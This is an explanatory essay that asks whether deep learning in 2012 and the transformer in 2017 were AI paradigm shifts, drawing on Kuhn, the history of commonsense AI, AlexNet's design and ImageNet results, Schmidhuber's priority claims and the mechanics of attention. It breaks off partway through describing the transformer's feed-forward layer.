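# Deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and whether AI needs another paradigm shift

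## The claim of two AI "big bangs" and the terms needed to judge it

Modern artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Popular histories usually give two dates for their rise. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in recognising the contents of photographs. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design for text that nearly all of today's large language models build on. Some writers treat these events as turning points that stand apart from the steady improvement around them, and some people in and around the field think AI needs one more such change before it can do everything people do.

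In *Has there been a second AI Big Bang?*, the writer Calum Chace calls the 2012 result a "Big Bang" for commercial as much as scientific reasons. He says that the margin of victory was surprising, and that AI, which had performed remarkable feats before without making much money, has since made the big technology companies very rich. He then asks whether the transformer was a second Big Bang, but spends the rest of the piece explaining how such systems work and doesn't give a verdict.

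Chace also hosts a podcast with David Wood, who chairs the group London Futurists. In the September 2022 episode of London Futurists' *AI overview*, a short series on the history of the field, the two ask about a slightly different candidate for the second big bang, large language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is a very large transformer, so choosing it over the 2017 paper gives some of the credit for the design to size. They also discuss a challenge to the 2012 story from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM (long short-term memory), the main network for text before 2017.

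Chace and Wood's notes for the series list no third big bang, and the two did not treat common sense as a barrier. In August 2022 they asked whether jobs that depend on creativity, compassion and common sense are safe from automation, and the answer in the London Futurists notes is "Probably not". The notes for an October episode with a guest, Ross Nordby, come closer to the common-sense argument, with the remark that machines do not yet have internal models of the world, "which we call common sense". But Nordby estimated in that episode that there was an even chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work) by 2030, so he evidently did not expect the gap to delay it for long.

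The case for a further shift must therefore be credited to other people, whose arguments differ. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's optimism, wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning was a better ladder, but that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon. He repeated the line in a later presentation for the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, where the moon stands for AGI. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the researcher Ege Erdil thinks that AI needs a new paradigm beyond larger versions of current designs. Separately, he thinks that common sense and agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, lag well behind other abilities. His colleague Matthew Barnett is more hopeful on both points. A contributor to *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong,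 made a still weaker claim, that the next shift was due, not that AI needed one. Transformers had arrived about five years after deep learning took off, early enough for the field to skip its usual slump, and another five years had since passed, so a naive extrapolation suggested that it was time for another shift.

### Other ways of counting

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, argued in an October 2018 talk that deep learning was the only breakthrough in AI's history. Quartz reported the talk in *There's only been one AI breakthrough*. Lee described the machines then making headlines for diagnosing cancer or beating champions at Go as "mere applications" of deep learning, and he did not expect many discoveries in the coming years. The transformer was sixteen months old when he spoke, but Quartz's account does not mention it. It is hard to tell whether Lee would have called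 it another application or had not yet seen what it could do.

One could also count more coarsely and put the main divide at the shift from hand-written rules to methods that extract rules or models from data. That shift was well under way before 2012, so on this view deep learning and the transformer both belong to one era of machine learning.

People who accept every fact in these three accounts could still count one, two or no big bangs, because the number depends on the criterion. Chace looks at money and surprise, Lee distinguishes discoveries from their uses, and someone who compares rules with data looks at where a system's knowledge comes from.

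### What a neural network is, and how training works

Lee's count has a technical basis, because the systems of 2012 and 2017 are both deep neural networks and engineers train them in essentially the same way.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

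output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums as they are. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single linear layer. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. "Deep" means only that there are many layers in between. In older image recognition, engineers designed the intermediate features (edges, corners, patches of texture) by hand, whereas a deep network learns its features during training.

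Training begins with random weights, and so with useless answers. The program runs an example through the network and computes the error (or loss), a single number *L* for how far the output lies from the right answer. Next it works out, for every weight, how much *L* would change if that weight rose slightly; the full list of these rates is the gradient. Backpropagation is the method that makes this affordable. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, so that one backward pass yields the rates for all the weights at once. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

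*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. If the rate for some weight is 0.5 and *η* is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program repeats this over many examples, usually in batches. The process isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights, but in practice it finds good ones, even for very large networks. The first transformers had around a hundred million weights and other adjustable numbers, by Chace's figures, and the largest now have trillions.

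People had to label the training pictures for the image contest. Pretraining, the first and general stage of training a language model, mostly avoids this work. Software splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network has to predict each token from those before it, so the right answer is already in the text. If the network gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Developers then train the model for narrower purposes, such as answering questions politely or working through a problem at length.

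The transformer changed what happens inside the layers, using an operation called attention, but kept this loop of error, gradient and adjustment. Some people who expect another shift think it will change the loop itself. Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, notes that deep learning needs its training data all at once, whereas people learn bit by bit. He also lists three limits that wide use has exposed: small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, training takes a great deal of data, and errors are hard to explain and therefore hard to fix.

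### What "paradigm shift" means

Whether a change inside the layers can count as a paradigm shift depends on what the phrase means. It comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who described how a mature science moves through stages in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

A paradigm starts from an exemplar, a concrete achievement so convincing that other researchers model their work on it and students learn the field by repeating it. Researchers then do what Kuhn called normal science. They solve puzzles whose form the paradigm has fixed, and they don't question the paradigm itself. Results that don't fit are called anomalies, and researchers live with most of them. When anomalies pile up or touch something central, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, in which rival schools argue about fundamentals. A revolution follows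 if a new exemplar wins the community over.

Chemistry was one of Kuhn's own cases. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists held that a burning substance gives off a material called phlogiston, and they worked out a good deal on that basis. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing material. Lavoisier's account, in which burning takes up oxygen, replaced the old one, and chemists came to expect an explanation to make the weights balance. However, the phlogiston theory had explained why metals resemble one another, and the new chemistry had no explanation for this for a long time. Kuhn thought this was typical. The two sides in a revolution disagree partly about which problems deserve an answer, so no single experiment settles the matter.

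In everyday talk about technology, "paradigm shift" is used much more loosely to mean any large jump in performance. A change can fit one sense without fitting the other. A faster chip may double a score without changing any method or standard. Copernicus's astronomy, the usual example of a scientific revolution, at first predicted the positions of the planets hardly better than Ptolemy's had.

So a graph of AI test scores cannot by itself establish a shift in Kuhn's sense. The relevant evidence is whose work researchers copied, what they stopped doing, what they began to accept as a good result, and whether they had felt any crisis beforehand. Kuhn's scheme may also fit AI badly, because it presupposes a mature science with a paradigm to overthrow. The title of Koch and Peterson (2024), *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, suggests a different path, from a field without a settled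 paradigm to one with little room for alternatives.

### Common sense, and why it looked so hard

AI researchers usually define commonsense knowledge as the facts an ordinary person is expected to know. Cognitive World's *Ain't Nuthin' So Non-Common As Common Sense* gives roughly this definition, which leaves out the ability to use those facts. A fuller definition is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that nearly everyone has, along with their ability to apply it in new situations. Someone with common sense knows without trying it that a sofa will not fit through a letterbox, and that a cup of tea will empty if turned upside down. If Anna puts her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them while she is out, someone with common sense also knows that Anna will look in the drawer.

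No single item of this kind is difficult. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Oren Etzioni* (2017), Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, illustrated this with questions about the relative sizes of things, how animals behave, and how paper differs from feathers and furniture. A programmer can supply the answer to any one of them, but a child of four or eight can answer billions of such questions, and it was unclear to him how a machine would acquire all that knowledge.

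The term "common sense" also covers physical skill. A presenter on Radiolab (2025) described AI agents in a simulated world that have to find a green orb behind walls, some of which are transparent. He said that mice and pigeons manage such tasks fairly easily, while the agents do poorly. On the same programme, the philosopher Stephen Cave said that handling objects and understanding gravity are a real challenge for these systems, and concluded that they lack "the common sense of a mouse", though they cope with mathematics. Researchers call this pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, Moravec's paradox. A program might answer all of Etzioni's questions in words and still fail to find the orb, so evidence about one kind of common sense does not apply to the other without further argument.

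The problem is nearly as old as the field. In "Programs with Common Sense" (1959), John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence a few years earlier, proposed a program called the advice taker that would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic. For McCarthy, the program would have common sense if it could deduce by itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. In his example, the program is given the premises that I am at my desk, that the desk and my car are at home, that one can walk around a home and drive around a county, and that home and the airport are in the same county. It should deduce that I can walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

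The deduction is easy, but nobody can list in advance everything that could make the plan fail, such as a flat battery, a closed road or borrowed keys. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is that a logical description of an action must somehow also convey everything the action leaves unchanged. For example, driving to the airport does not change the color of the house. People never think to mention this, but a program that works by strict deduction needs either the fact itself or a rule from which to derive it.

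Douglas Lenat concluded that people would have to type in commonsense knowledge by hand. In 1984 he began Cyc, a knowledge base in which trained staff wrote everyday facts in a formal language, with software to draw inferences from them. His motto was "Intelligence is ten million rules", according to IQ.HSE's *Machines with Common Sense*, and in nearly four decades the project described hundreds of thousands of concepts and millions of relationships between them. When Lenat appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, Fridman still introduced the acquisition and use of commonsense knowledge as "the core problem of artificial intelligence". One problem with Cyc's method was the labour, since a person had to think of each relationship and consider how the software would use it. Another was that systems of this type cannot learn or go beyond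 the people whose expertise they contain, according to London Futurists' summary of a September 2022 discussion between Chace, Wood and the DeepMind researcher Aleksa Gordić.

Pretraining offers a way to avoid entering this knowledge by hand. Much of what Lenat's staff wrote down is implicit in ordinary text, and a network that has to predict the next word of a story about Anna's keys will do better if its weights encode where she will look. How much a network can learn this way is disputed. A sceptic can argue that people seldom write down what everyone knows, and that predicting sentences about falling cups is different from having a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict what the cup will do.

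### Three separate questions

The slogan that AI has had two big bangs and needs a third runs together several questions, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether the events of 2012 and 2017 were paradigm shifts is, in Kuhn's sense, a question about the history and sociology of a research community, and in the loose sense, a question about the size of jumps on a trend line. The answer may also differ between the two events. One can consistently regard deep learning as a revolution and the transformer as very productive normal science within it.

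Whether AI needs another shift comparable to these depends on the goal. Marcus's goal is AGI, a far higher bar than the questions of Etzioni's four-year-old. A third goal is for AI to learn from new experience after training and retain what it learns. Current methods might be enough for one of these goals but not another. An existing failure also doesn't by itself show that AI needs a new paradigm, since more data, more computing power or a modest change of method sometimes fixes it.

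Even if AI needs another shift, it could be two years away or thirty. Estimates of the timing often rely on the 2012 and 2017 dates, so they depend on how shifts are counted. The LessWrong contributor extrapolates from the interval between deep learning and the transformer, but on Lee's count there is no such interval. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses a rule of thumb that needs only one date, which is that the expected wait for the next shift equals the time since the last one. The result still depends on which date is chosen, and he gets a longer wait for a shift on the scale of deep learning than for one on the scale of the transformer.

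## How a neural network won the 2012 image contest

Alex Krizhevsky built the network that won in 2012, now called AlexNet, with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It beat every rival by a wide margin, but most of its parts were old, and a Swiss group had already won several smaller contests with a similar design.

### The contest and the methods that led it

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 the contest's organisers used 1,000 categories and gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs. They tested the programs on at least 100,000 others. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected candidate pictures from image search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to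 vote on whether each one showed, for example, a Burmese cat. A later check of 1,500 test pictures found five wrong labels. PASCAL VOC, the contest that set the pattern for such competitions, had 20 categories and roughly 20,000 pictures. It had a single category for dogs, whereas the ImageNet contest had 120 breeds from 2012.

Each picture has one correct label even if it shows several things, so a program may give five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among the five. If a picture labeled "lemon" also shows a knife, a program that lists the knife first and the lemon fourth still gets it right. The top-1 error counts only the first guess and is much higher.

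The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 both worked in three stages. First, a hand-designed formula such as SIFT described each small patch of a picture by the directions in which its brightness changed. A second procedure combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Finally, a classifier, usually a support vector machine, learned from the labelled examples how to weigh those numbers for each category. The labels therefore had little or no influence on the first two stages. If the formula discarded a detail that separates two breeds of terrier, the classifier could not recover it, even with more labelled pictures.

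### How AlexNet works

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton replaced these stages with one network that learned every step from pixels to label. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The network has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position. The last three are fully connected, which means every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

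A filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The network lays it over one patch of the picture, multiplies the 363 numbers there by the filter's 363 weights and adds up the results. The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the sum with the same weights, for 55 positions across and 55 down. There are 96 filters, so the layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 outputs. (The 2012 paper gives a smaller number, which the authors corrected in a reprint.) Leaving aside the constant that goes with each filter, the layer needs

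96 × (11 × 11 × 3) = 34,848 weights.

If every output had its own weight for every input number, the same layer would need

150,528 × 290,400 ≈ 43.7 billion weights.

That is about 1.25 million times as many, and over 700 times as many as the whole of AlexNet has (60 million). Using so many fewer parameters does little harm because an edge looks much the same anywhere in a photograph, so a detector that works in one place works in all of them. Nobody programmed the network to look for edges, but after training its first filters detected coloured blobs and edges at various angles, much like features that engineers had been designing by hand.

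In every layer except the last, *f* is max(0, *x*), the function mentioned earlier that sets negative sums to zero. Units that use it are called rectified linear units. Earlier networks mostly used smooth curves such as tanh, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs. Where the curve is flat, the gradient is almost zero, so the weights hardly change and training is slow.

Pooling comes after the first, second and fifth layers. The network passes a 3 × 3 window over each filter's outputs in steps of two and keeps only the largest value in each window. This shrinks the data and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. AlexNet also uses local response normalisation, which scales an output down when other filters respond strongly at the same spot.

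A network this large can memorise its training pictures, which is called overfitting. A choice among 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. The team reduced overfitting mainly through data augmentation and dropout. For data augmentation, the program cut random 224 × 224 squares out of each 256 × 256 picture, mirrored half of them on average and shifted their colours slightly, so that the network rarely received exactly the same input twice. For dropout, the program set the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half for each training example. This prevented units from depending on particular other units, so each had to learn something useful in many combinations. During testing, the program kept all units in these layers active and halved their outputs.

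Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games and had 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so he put half of the filters on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the pictures.

### The winning errors from 2010 to 2015

Accounts of the contest give AlexNet's error as either 15.3% or 16.4%. Both figures are right, but they come from different combinations of networks. One network of the kind just described had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced it to 16.4%. The team got 15.3% by adding two more networks, which it had first trained on the whole autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, with 15 million pictures. The 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with other years because it comes from networks trained only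 on the data that the organisers supplied. In their abstract, Krizhevsky and colleagues compare the 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2%, which makes their lead look about a point larger than it was on equal data.

The figures below for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of error removed |
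|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |

In percentage points, the error rate fell by far the most in 2012, almost four times as much as the year before. But there was also more error left to remove than in later years, and the improvements of 2014 and 2015 removed a larger share of what remained. The 2012 result therefore looks more like the first of several large cuts than a single leap, although the pace before 2012 is uncertain because there is only one earlier interval to compare.

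The organisers also replaced 321 categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012, so the first three rows do not describe exactly the same task. But the network also beat hand-designed methods on fixed data. On the 2010 test set, those methods had cut the error rate from 28.2% to 25.7% by the time Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote, and their network reached 17.0%. The 2012 runner-up, which used Fisher vectors (an older way of combining patch descriptions), did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

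The later cuts took new ideas too. He and colleagues found that simply adding layers eventually made a network worse, even on its own training pictures: a plain network with 34 layers had a higher error than one with 18. Their remedy was to let a block of layers compute a correction *F*(*x*) to its input and then add the input back:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

Training can then push an unhelpful block's weights towards zero, so that the block passes its input through. With these shortcuts the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one, and the winning entry in 2015 combined networks of up to 152 layers.

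That entry was the first contest winner to beat human performance on the task. It is often described as the first system of any kind to do so, for instance in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), but two groups had already done it outside the contest in February 2015, according to *Deep Image* (2015), which puts the human error at 5.1%. The organisers retired the classification task after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

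### What each component contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several parts of AlexNet helped by leaving them out or replacing them with simpler versions, a test called an ablation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error was with each part.

| Component | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards and twice the filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
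| Local response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling windows | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour shifts in training | over 1 | not given |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |

None of these comes close to explaining a lead of almost ten points. The team gave no such figure for the parts that probably mattered more. They reported that a small four-layer network with rectified linear units reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, six times faster than one with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked these units first among their design features, since they could not have experimented with such large networks without them. For random crops and mirror images, and for dropout, they reported only that removing either technique made the network overfit substantially.

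The ablations also don't test the two things that were hardest to remove, the million labelled pictures and the computing power. Later work gives a little evidence about the other components. Kaiming He and colleagues kept convolution and rectified linear units in their 2015 network but used no dropout, so dropout evidently wasn't essential to accuracy once other techniques were available.

### What was old and what was new

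The winning network was trained by backpropagation, a method that was at least 26 years old. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) traces it to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, which showed that the method could train networks with several layers. Others had published the underlying mathematics earlier. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network with convolutional and downsampling layers in 1979. Yann LeCun's team trained such networks by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, and banks later used the approach to read the digits on cheques.

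Researchers then largely lost interest in convolutional networks and turned to methods with a firmer theoretical basis, including support vector machines, according to *Ten years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2023). The Toronto team's prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says many had wrongly concluded that a deep network starting from random weights was too hard to train. It argues that the networks of the 1980s had needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

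Large labelled datasets and the computing power to use them had both arrived only recently. Before ImageNet appeared in 2009, most labelled collections held tens of thousands of pictures. In early 2012 a Swiss group estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that well-written code for graphics cards ran another 50 to 100 times faster. Dropout was also new under that name, and Hinton's group had published it only months before the contest. The Toronto group gave much of the credit to the people who had developed convolutional networks over the years, and called the labelled data "the essential missing ingredient". The 2012 result thus came largely from using an old method at a new scale, with a few additions that made the scale manageable.

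### The earlier wins and Schmidhuber's objection

Deep networks had begun to succeed at other tasks before 2012. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) dates the breakthrough in speech recognition to a 2011 Microsoft system. In 2009, LSTM networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano won three handwriting recognition competitions, covering French, Arabic and Farsi.

The same laboratory produced the closest precursor to AlexNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes convolutional networks trained by plain backpropagation on graphics cards, including the GTX 580 that Krizhevsky would use. The networks had max-pooling but used tanh units, and the group tested them on small pictures of digits, toys and objects. In August 2011 the group won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate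 of 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people. A follow-up report, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, February 2012), shows that the group was also averaging the predictions of several networks, as the Toronto team did later that year.

Schmidhuber (2021) argued in an anniversary essay, *2011*, that the revolution in computer vision started with his team's network, DanNet, named after Dan Cireşan. By his count, it won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and the detection of cancer in tissue samples. He grants that rectified linear units and dropout helped AlexNet, but says that neither was necessary to win such contests and that both had forerunners, from 1969 and 1990 respectively. In his view, the important advance at the time was making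 known techniques run fast on graphics cards.

Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the matter, but the record supports much of his claim. He was announcing the wins in March 2012, half a year before AlexNet's, so he did not construct the claim afterwards (Schmidhuber, 2012). The New York Times had mentioned the traffic-sign result, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions* (2012). Sebastian Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, also puts Cireşan's networks a year before AlexNet. He adds that other groups had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards in 2006, 2009 and 2010, with less flexible code, so the approach predates the Lugano group's work too.

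Schmidhuber also wrote in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that groups at Toronto, Stanford and Google had adopted his team's networks, but this claim is harder to support. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite both Swiss papers and call their own two-card design "somewhat similar" to the Swiss one. However, they wrote and published their own code, and these citations don't establish that they built on the earlier networks.

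Schmidhuber's team had solved more than toy problems. For the handwriting task in their 2012 report, Cireşan and colleagues trained on about 939,000 images of 3,755 Chinese characters, which is more categories than ImageNet's contest had and not many fewer examples. They cut the best previous error from 10.0% to 6.5%, or by about 35%. This was close to AlexNet's margin in the ImageNet contest, where its error was 37% below the runner-up's.

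The pictures, however, were very different from ImageNet's. Each character was centred alone in a grey square of 48 × 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers, compared with 150,528 for AlexNet. The traffic signs were colour photographs, but the group cropped them to the sign. In an ImageNet photograph, the dog may be half hidden behind a sofa. Most vision researchers, according to the Toronto authors' prologue, thought a network would never learn to classify such pictures from examples alone, and the Swiss wins had not changed that belief.

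Other researchers' behaviour also supports the later date. Russakovsky and colleagues list six teams for the 2012 contest. Judging by the methods they cite for each, all but Toronto still relied on hand-designed features, a year after the traffic-sign win. But Schmidhuber's group didn't present its work at the main vision conference until July 2012, so the news had had little time to spread.

The year 2011 is best seen as when the method was shown to work, and 2012 as when it convinced the people who worked on photographs. If a big bang is judged by its effect, 2012 can still stand. But the objection does weaken the idea of a sudden, isolated discovery. Between 2009 and 2012, deep networks from at least three groups won in handwriting, speech, traffic signs and finally photographs. If Toronto had not entered, another team would probably have had a similar success with ImageNet before long.

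### How quickly others followed

Researchers who heard the results were impressed, but some doubted that they would carry over to other tasks. Within the contest, most entrants adopted deep convolutional networks in less than a year. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used these networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams, and almost all of them used the networks.

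Convolutional networks took a little longer to take over object detection, in which a program must find and outline every object in a picture. The winner in 2013 still started from hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. A year later the leading teams had built their systems around such networks, and the best score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100. More training data contributed to this, but the organisers estimated that each addition raised the score by only about one to four points.

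The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that the network "triggered an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision". The Toronto team was judging its own work, but the contest entries support its statement that the field switched within a year or two. By then, the reprint adds, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and many other companies were using deep networks widely.

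Some companies had started using neural networks before AlexNet. Microsoft had its speech system, and Schmidhuber reports that his group introduced its networks to the steelmaker ArcelorMittal in 2011 to find defects in steel. Researchers from companies had also won the image contest before, from NEC in 2010 and Xerox in 2011, but Clarifai, Google and Microsoft won from 2013 to 2015 with convolutional networks.

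## How the transformer works and how it spread after 2017

While convolutional networks were taking over image recognition, language researchers mostly used recurrent networks. A program can crop every photograph to the same size, but sentences vary in length, and a word near the end may depend on one near the start. A recurrent network handles this by processing one token at a time and keeping a running summary. The transformer replaced these sequential steps with direct comparisons between tokens, which a graphics card can carry out all at once.

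### The limits of recurrent networks

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the simplest recurrent network as a single update:

*s*ₜ = tanh(*W*ᴿ*s*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ᴵ*x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the current token, expressed as a list of numbers, and *s*ₜ₋₁ is the summary (or state) left by the tokens before it. The two weight matrices are the same at every step. To train the network, backpropagation goes back through every step in turn. If each step shrinks the gradient by a tenth, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, is left after fifty tokens, and the network learns almost nothing about connections between tokens that far apart. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

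The LSTM eases the problem with a second state, *c*, which can pass through many steps nearly unchanged:

*c*ₜ = *r*ₜ ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ ⊙ *z*ₜ

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The gates *r* and *i* are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The LSTM keeps what it has stored where *r* is close to 1 and discards it where *r* is close to 0. The list *z* holds the new information.

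But the gates at step 500 depend on the state after step 499, so a computer cannot start on step 500 early, however many processors it has. Engineers could train on several sentences at once, but memory limits how many long ones fit. The state is also the same size whether it has to summarise five words or five hundred.

### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

In 2014 a typical neural translator consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single list was a bottleneck. Their encoder kept a separate list *h* for every source word. Before each output word, a small network scored how well each of these lists fitted the decoder's current state.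 The program turned the scores into weights *α* that add up to one, and the decoder received the weighted average:

context for output word *i* = *α*ᵢ₁*h*₁ + *α*ᵢ₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ᵢₙ*h*ₙ

Backpropagation trained the scoring network along with everything else, so nobody had to mark which French word went with which English one.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation networks with and without attention on the same English and French texts, for about five days each. Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those in human translations. The gain was largest on long sentences, where quality dropped steeply without attention but the best version with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status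 as a health care worker". The network without attention translated the first half correctly but then made the right depend on a state of health.

Moses, an older, non-neural system, still led with 33.3. The neural translators had vocabularies of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, an attention network that had trained for longer beat Moses by 36.2 to 35.6. Attention had largely solved the problem of distance, but the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so training was as sequential as before.

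### Inside the transformer

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Two earlier translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, also handled all positions at once, but they used convolutions, which need more operations to connect words that are further apart. Self-attention, in which the tokens of a text draw on one another, already existed too, though nearly always alongside a recurrent network.

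A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard 2017 model. It multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A token's query determines which other tokens it draws on, its key determines which queries it matches, and its value is what it contributes to them. The whole operation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

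The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key. The product *QK*ᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one.

In a small example, a token has the query (1, 0) and can draw on three tokens, A, B and C. Each key has two entries, so *d*ₖ = 2 and the divisor is √2, or about 1.41.

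| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 | (10, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | (0, 10) |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 | (5, 5) |

The output is the average of the values with these weights:

0.40 × (10, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 10) + 0.40 × (5, 5) = (6, 4)

A and C contribute twice as much as B because their keys match the query better. With a longer query, (4, 0), the weights would be about 0.49, 0.03 and 0.49, so B would contribute almost nothing. Training can therefore make attention broad or selective by adjusting the matrices that produce queries and keys.

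Dividing by √*d*ₖ matters more for vectors of realistic size. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ, so with 64 entries, scores of 8 or −8 are common. A gap of 8 between two scores would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other, and the softmax gradient would be almost zero, leaving the model little to learn from. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

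Because the weights must add up to one, attention has to give weight to some tokens even when none is relevant. A query of (0, 0) would give A, B and C a third each. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes several remedies, such as adding one to the total that softmax divides by, or multiplying the output by a gate. Some production models now use a gated variant instead of the exact 2017 formula.

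The standard model runs eight copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers, and another matrix combines their results. Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads while holding the computation constant. One head scored 24.9 BLEU on their development set, eight or 16 scored 25.8, and 32 scored 25.4. Some heads in the trained model appeared to follow grammar, for example by linking "making" to the distant words "more difficult".

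Attention itself does not depend on word order. If A and B swapped places, the output would still be (6, 4). The model therefore adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector to encode the token's position. Position vectors learned in training worked equally well.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately:

FFN(*x*) = max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂

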